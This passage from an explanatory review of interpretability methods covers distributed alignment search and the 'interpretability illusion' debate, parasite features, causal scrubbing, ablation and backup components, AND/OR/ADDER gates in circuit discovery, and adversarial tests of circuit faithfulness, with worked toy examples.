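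Take 1 as the base and 5 as the source. Swapping $h_3$ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. A swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines $h_1$ and $h_2$, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5. The difference between the inputs comes from $h_1$, and the swap transfers half of it to $h_2$, which never receives it in normal operation. The swap produces the source's output for every base and source, so the direction's interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

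Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in the MLP layer between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this layer. The layer maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so it has at least 2,304 dimensions of disconnected directions like $h_1$, along which changes don't affect its output.

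| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of 100% would leave the two names level on average. The first two rows are the most informative. The whole layer includes every direction in it, so if one direction normally carried the signal, swapping the whole layer should matter too, but doing so made the right name slightly more likely. The layer could contain two signals that normally cancel, so that swapping only one of them has an effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but find it implausible, because their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such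 a pair.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped to develop DAS, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the directions given that label reflect the geometry of a network's activations, and that an interpretability method should be able to discover them.

Wu and colleagues first object that the check for disconnected parts would also reject good directions. Their example is $h_3$ in the small network, where removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, they calculate that a swap along this remainder gives only 1.8. But the swap formula requires a vector of length 1, and the remainder's length is about 0.45. After rescaling, the swap gives 5 and $h_3$ passes, although they write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger.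 The suspect direction also passes after rescaling, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same direction as it does for $h_3$. The check therefore can't distinguish the two in this network, which supports their doubts about the check but not their calculation.

They also argue that the small network copies its input in more than one way, much as x − x + x does. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the roles of the directions are artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer would swap them. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

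The other main objection is about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues conclude that DAS failed to find anything in the MLP layer, because only 4.2% of the answers changed. The logit difference can fall by a large fraction without changing the answer. For example, it falls by about half if the right name's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three components with this much influence could together change the answer.

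The two groups agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues found a direction with an accuracy of about 70%. Wu and colleagues also reproduced the result for the MLP layer. If we count changed answers, the MLP direction in GPT-2 hardly passes the interchange test, so it isn't a good example of a direction that passes even though the model doesn't use it. The small network is still a clear example of this.

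The two sides also have different ideas of what an account is for. Wu and colleagues judge an account by how well it lets us control the model through interventions, though they don't quite claim that prediction and control are all we could want. At 100% accuracy, they would call the algorithm a faithful explanation of how the network behaves "under the set of interventions we perform". A direction that works through a dormant path can meet that standard.

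### Directions that are already active

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem that doesn't require a dormant path. A method such as DAS connects a direction that distinguishes the inputs to another that steers the output, even though the model doesn't connect them. Unlike $h_2$, the steering direction can be one the model uses all the time, so looking for dormant directions may not expose the problem.

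Their thought experiment starts with a language model that outputs "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior doesn't change. Suppose the neuron's value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the value along the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The base prompt is "The man next to the counter" and the source prompt is "The woman next to the counter". Replacing the base's value along the direction halfway between gender and number with the source's raises the number value from −1 to 1, and the model continues with "are". Gender now seems to control the verb, although the gender neuron can't affect anything in the intact model.

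In this case an ordinary run refutes the account, because the model continues both sentences with "is". A false connection is harder to detect when the account also gives the right answers without intervention. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS found such connections in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. These experiments used linear maps, a class only slightly larger than rotations. *Parasite Features* concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account.

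### When the map can be anything

DAS can also use a more general map φ. It converts the activations into new variables, swaps some of these between base and source, and converts the result back. For a network N and an algorithm A, the claim is

$$\exists\,\varphi\;\forall\,(b,s):\quad N_{\varphi}(b,s)=A(b,s)$$

where $N_{\varphi}(b,s)$ is the network's answer on base b after a swap from source s, and $A(b,s)$ is the algorithm's. This has the same form as the claim that some mask works for all inputs.

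In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove the triviality theorem that Geiger and colleagues discuss. It states that such a φ exists for every algorithm that solves the network's task. Besides the conditions mentioned earlier, the theorem requires a countable set of inputs and, in every layer, activations that lead to each possible output.

Roughly, the argument works because the activations at each layer identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute the algorithm's intermediate values from those activations, whether or not the network computes them. After the swap, the map can also produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires, so the map performs the computation attributed to the network.

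The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find such a map, but some can be learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained maps between an IOI algorithm and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one intermediate value records the order of the names. With maps made of small reversible neural networks, they reached 100% accuracy even when the language models had random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, although those models never learned the task. For the largest model, the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start of training, though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The search doesn't always succeed. For a simpler network that compared pairs of inputs, one algorithm's accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map.

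A random network can get a perfect score on this test, so passing it doesn't by itself show that a model uses the circuit. The test can still be informative if the map is restricted. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. Testing the map on new names also helps. When the training and test names didn't overlap, accuracy on the IOI task was low, so the complex map had probably memorized facts about particular names.

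Linear maps are a reasonable choice only if models store the relevant values linearly. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do so. Sutter, Minder and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear storage stronger. If they are right, a linear map will miss some real mechanisms, while a more powerful map may show mechanisms that don't exist. They offer no general rule for choosing between these errors. *Parasite Features* adds that a linear map can also show a false mechanism, though it has much less freedom to do so.

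### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test whether a change inside the network has the predicted effect. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests whether changes that shouldn't matter leave the model's performance intact. It needs an account of which parts matter and what each of them holds. It then works back from the output:

1. Choose an input, and find the parts that feed directly into the output.
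2. For each part that matters on the account, draw another input at random for which the part should hold the same value.
3. For each part that doesn't matter on the account, draw any input at random.
4. Compute the activation of each part that matters from parts further back, choosing replacements for those by the same rules.
5. Run the rest of the network on these activations, and compare its performance with the intact model's over many inputs.

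Suppose the account is that only A matters in the toy network and that it holds max(0, x). The inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and we run the network on 1. A keeps its value of 1, because no other input gives the same max(0, x). B can take its value from any of the four inputs, so it contributes 2, 1, 0 or 0, and the output is 3, 2, 1 or 1. The intact network returns 1, so the scrubbed one is wrong half the time, and we can reject the account. Zero ablation of B would have given 1, so the account would have passed that test on this input.

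In this example, a false account can also pass if we test only on 1 and 2, because B is always zero and replacing its value changes nothing. An account can also pass by being too detailed. If it treats every input as different at every part, the only permitted replacement is the original activation, so scrubbing leaves the model unchanged and the account passes without explaining anything. A pass is stronger evidence when the account permits many replacements between inputs that look quite different.

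### Removing the circuit

If we remove the route through A from the toy network, it returns 0 for every positive input. This damage is evidence that the network needs the route for positive inputs, and it does. But removal can also do harm for unrelated reasons. Suppose a network outputs x + C − 5, where component C always returns 5. Setting C to zero makes every answer wrong by 5, although C carries no information about x. Mean ablation would reveal this, because it sets C to its average value of 5 and leaves the answers unchanged.

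A more common problem is that removing the circuit does no harm even though the model uses it. Suppose that when the answer is yes, component P adds 1 to the output and a backup component adds max(0, 1 − P). Normally P is 1, so the backup adds 0. If we remove P, the backup adds 1 and the output stays the same. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network doesn't use P.

Wang and colleagues found backups of this kind for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. These backup name mover heads take over copying the right name when researchers switch off the regular name movers. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in large language models, which they called the hydra effect. When they ablated an earlier part of a model, later components that normally contribute little became active. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes this as overdetermination,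 in which several causes are each enough to produce the same result.

Yu and colleagues report that models still performed adequately after they removed circuits found by activation patching. They took this as a sign that the circuits had left out essential parts. That may well be true, but the intact models may still have used the removed circuits.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains which kinds of circuit a search is likely to miss. It distinguishes three ways a component can combine input from several senders. With an AND gate, the component has its effect only if every sender is active. With an OR gate, one active sender is enough. With an ADDER gate, each sender contributes a share of the effect.

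Patching can test a sender in two directions. Noising starts with a run on the normal prompt and replaces one sender's activation with its value on the corrupted prompt. Denoising starts with a run on the corrupted prompt and restores one sender's normal activation. For two senders, the receiver's effect changes as follows:

| Gate | Both active | One active | Neither active | Noising one sender | Denoising one sender |
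|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Changes the effect | No change |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | No change | Changes the effect |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | Changes the effect | Changes the effect |

Most circuit searches use noising, so they miss some or all of the senders in an OR gate. EAP scores each edge with the others in place, so neither sender seems to matter. ACDC cuts the first sender it tests because nothing changes, but must then keep the other. The resulting circuit is faithful, but if we remove it, the sender that ACDC cut is still in the rest of the network and can perform the same function by itself. Which sender ACDC keeps depends on the search order, which may partly explain why repeated searches find circuits with low overlap.

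A circuit can therefore be faithful or complete without being both. The smallest faithful circuit needs all the AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal stops the model from performing the task needs all the OR and ADDER edges but only one edge from each AND gate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues recommend searching with both noising and denoising. They classify an edge as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

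In GPT-2 small, they checked these labels on the IOI task by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one edge into an OR gate made little difference, but this partly follows from how the label is defined, because noising hadn't selected those edges. The comparison between removing one edge and removing two is more informative, and its results matched the predictions for all three gates. In Wang and colleagues' account, the senders in an OR gate almost always had the same function, as we would expect of backups, while those in an AND gate usually had different functions.

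At the same number of edges, removing circuits found in both directions harmed task performance more than removing circuits found by noising alone. Repeated searches in both directions also produced more similar circuits. With Edge Pruning and circuits of 1,000 edges, two IOI circuits differed in about 90 fewer edges on average than with noising alone.

The three gates don't cover every case. An XOR gate has an effect only when exactly one of its two senders is active. Changing one sender then makes a difference under both noising and denoising, so the method would label the gate an ADDER. The labels also depend on each search's cut-off. If noising keeps many more edges than denoising, the method will mislabel some ADDER edges as AND edges.

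### Requiring every ablation to work

The standard faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, so a search can drop important parts whose effects cancel. Ablating smaller sets can expose the cancellation, because ablating only one of two such parts changes the score.

This leads to a stronger requirement. Let out(m) be the parts outside the circuit given by mask m, and let $f_{-S}$ be the model with only the parts in S ablated. The claim becomes

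$$\exists\, m\;\forall\, S\subseteq\text{out}(m):\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f_{-S}(x),\,f(x)\bigr)\bigr]\le\varepsilon$$

The usual test checks only the case where S contains everything outside the circuit. In the stricter test, a single harmful set S refutes a proposed circuit, so the circuit is much less likely to pass by luck.

There are too many sets to test them all. Some researchers choose sets at random, while others search for the worst one by gradient ascent, adjusting a second mask to make the loss as high as possible. Both approaches come from parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler pieces and identifies which ones the model needs for a given input. Testing random sets takes less compute but can miss rare failures. If one set in 1,000 breaks the circuit, 100 random sets have about a 10% chance of including one.

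An adversary with too much freedom can also make a faithful circuit fail the test. Suppose 10,000 parts outside the circuit are irrelevant to the task, and on each prompt each of them raises or lowers the right name's score by 0.01 at random. Ablating a random half typically changes the score by less than 1. But an adversary that can choose a new set for every prompt can ablate only the roughly 5,000 parts that raise the score, which lowers it by about 50.

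One remedy is to have the adversary choose a single set of parts for a whole batch of prompts. If the noise is independent across 1,000 prompts, a part that helps on one prompt hurts on another, and the most damaging set lowers the average score by only about 1.3. The adversary can still easily exploit a real cancellation that recurs across the batch.

This test checks whether a circuit works only because of a convenient choice of ablation, but not whether the circuit is complete. If two separate routes can each perform the task, a circuit containing only one of them can pass however the rest of the network is ablated.

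### Mistakes on new kinds of input

A circuit can pass every test on one kind of input and still differ from the model on another. In the toy network, the subnetwork for max(0, x) passes every test on positive numbers but differs from the full network on negative ones. The most useful inputs to test are those on which the model makes mistakes, because a circuit that merely solves the task is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

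A circuit can match the model's accuracy without giving the same answers, so this comparison needs more than accuracy. Suppose both get 80% of new two-choice prompts right. If their errors are unrelated, they give the same answer on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of prompts. If they make the same errors, they agree on all of them. The difference is clearer on the prompts that the model gets wrong, where the circuit would repeat only 20% of the errors in the first case and all of them in the second.

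Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified Circuits* that a circuit found with photographs of crocodiles on land may fail on crocodiles in water or in cartoons. Their method repeats the search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps only components that almost every search selects. It guarantees that decisions about these components won't change if someone adds, deletes or replaces a limited number of examples. For instance, if each example has a 90% chance of being left out of a subset and at least 95% of searches must agree, the guarantee covers any five such edits.

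On new kinds of images, these circuits had up to 56% higher accuracy than ordinary ones and used fewer neurons. This is good evidence that they depend less on accidental features of the examples. But the comparison measured accuracy and stability, and didn't test whether the circuit and the model make the same errors. If the model fails to recognize a cartoon crocodile, a circuit that recognizes it describes the model less accurately than one that also fails.

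Shared errors can also come from outside the mechanism. If an early component encodes a rare name incorrectly, every circuit that relies on that component will get the name wrong, however it processes the name afterwards. Errors are better evidence when they follow from a specific step in the account. For example, Gao and colleagues used the averaging in their bracket-counting circuit to predict failures on long lists.

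### Prediction and control, or the real mechanism

How much of this testing we need depends partly on what we want from an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as scientific realism, because it aims to discover the one true algorithm behind a model's behaviour. The paper takes a pragmatic position instead, and treats an explanation as a simpler model that helps us predict and control the network. On this view, researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, including questions about interventions, and judge it by how well it answers them. Once a circuit answers them well, researchers don't also need to claim that the network "really" uses it.

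A realist can reply that a circuit may predict and control the model in every test so far for the wrong reason, then fail the next test. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, for example, the suspect direction and $h_3$ give the same results in every interchange intervention. But if we remove $h_1$, the network still computes x, while swaps along the suspect direction stop working because the direction's two units no longer vary with the input. Someone who knew that $h_1$ had no connection to the output would have predicted both results.

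A pragmatist can accept this by adding the removal of $h_1$ to the list of questions. The two positions then recommend many of the same experiments, and a pragmatist may need demanding ones. For example, a circuit that includes only one branch of an OR gate may be enough to predict a model's answers, but someone who wants to stop the behaviour by removing the circuit also needs to know about the other branch.

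Pragmatists and realists still differ when two accounts answer every stated question equally well. A pragmatist has no reason to choose between them. A realist would want to know whether the network contains both mechanisms or only one, and would look for an intervention for which the two accounts predict different results.
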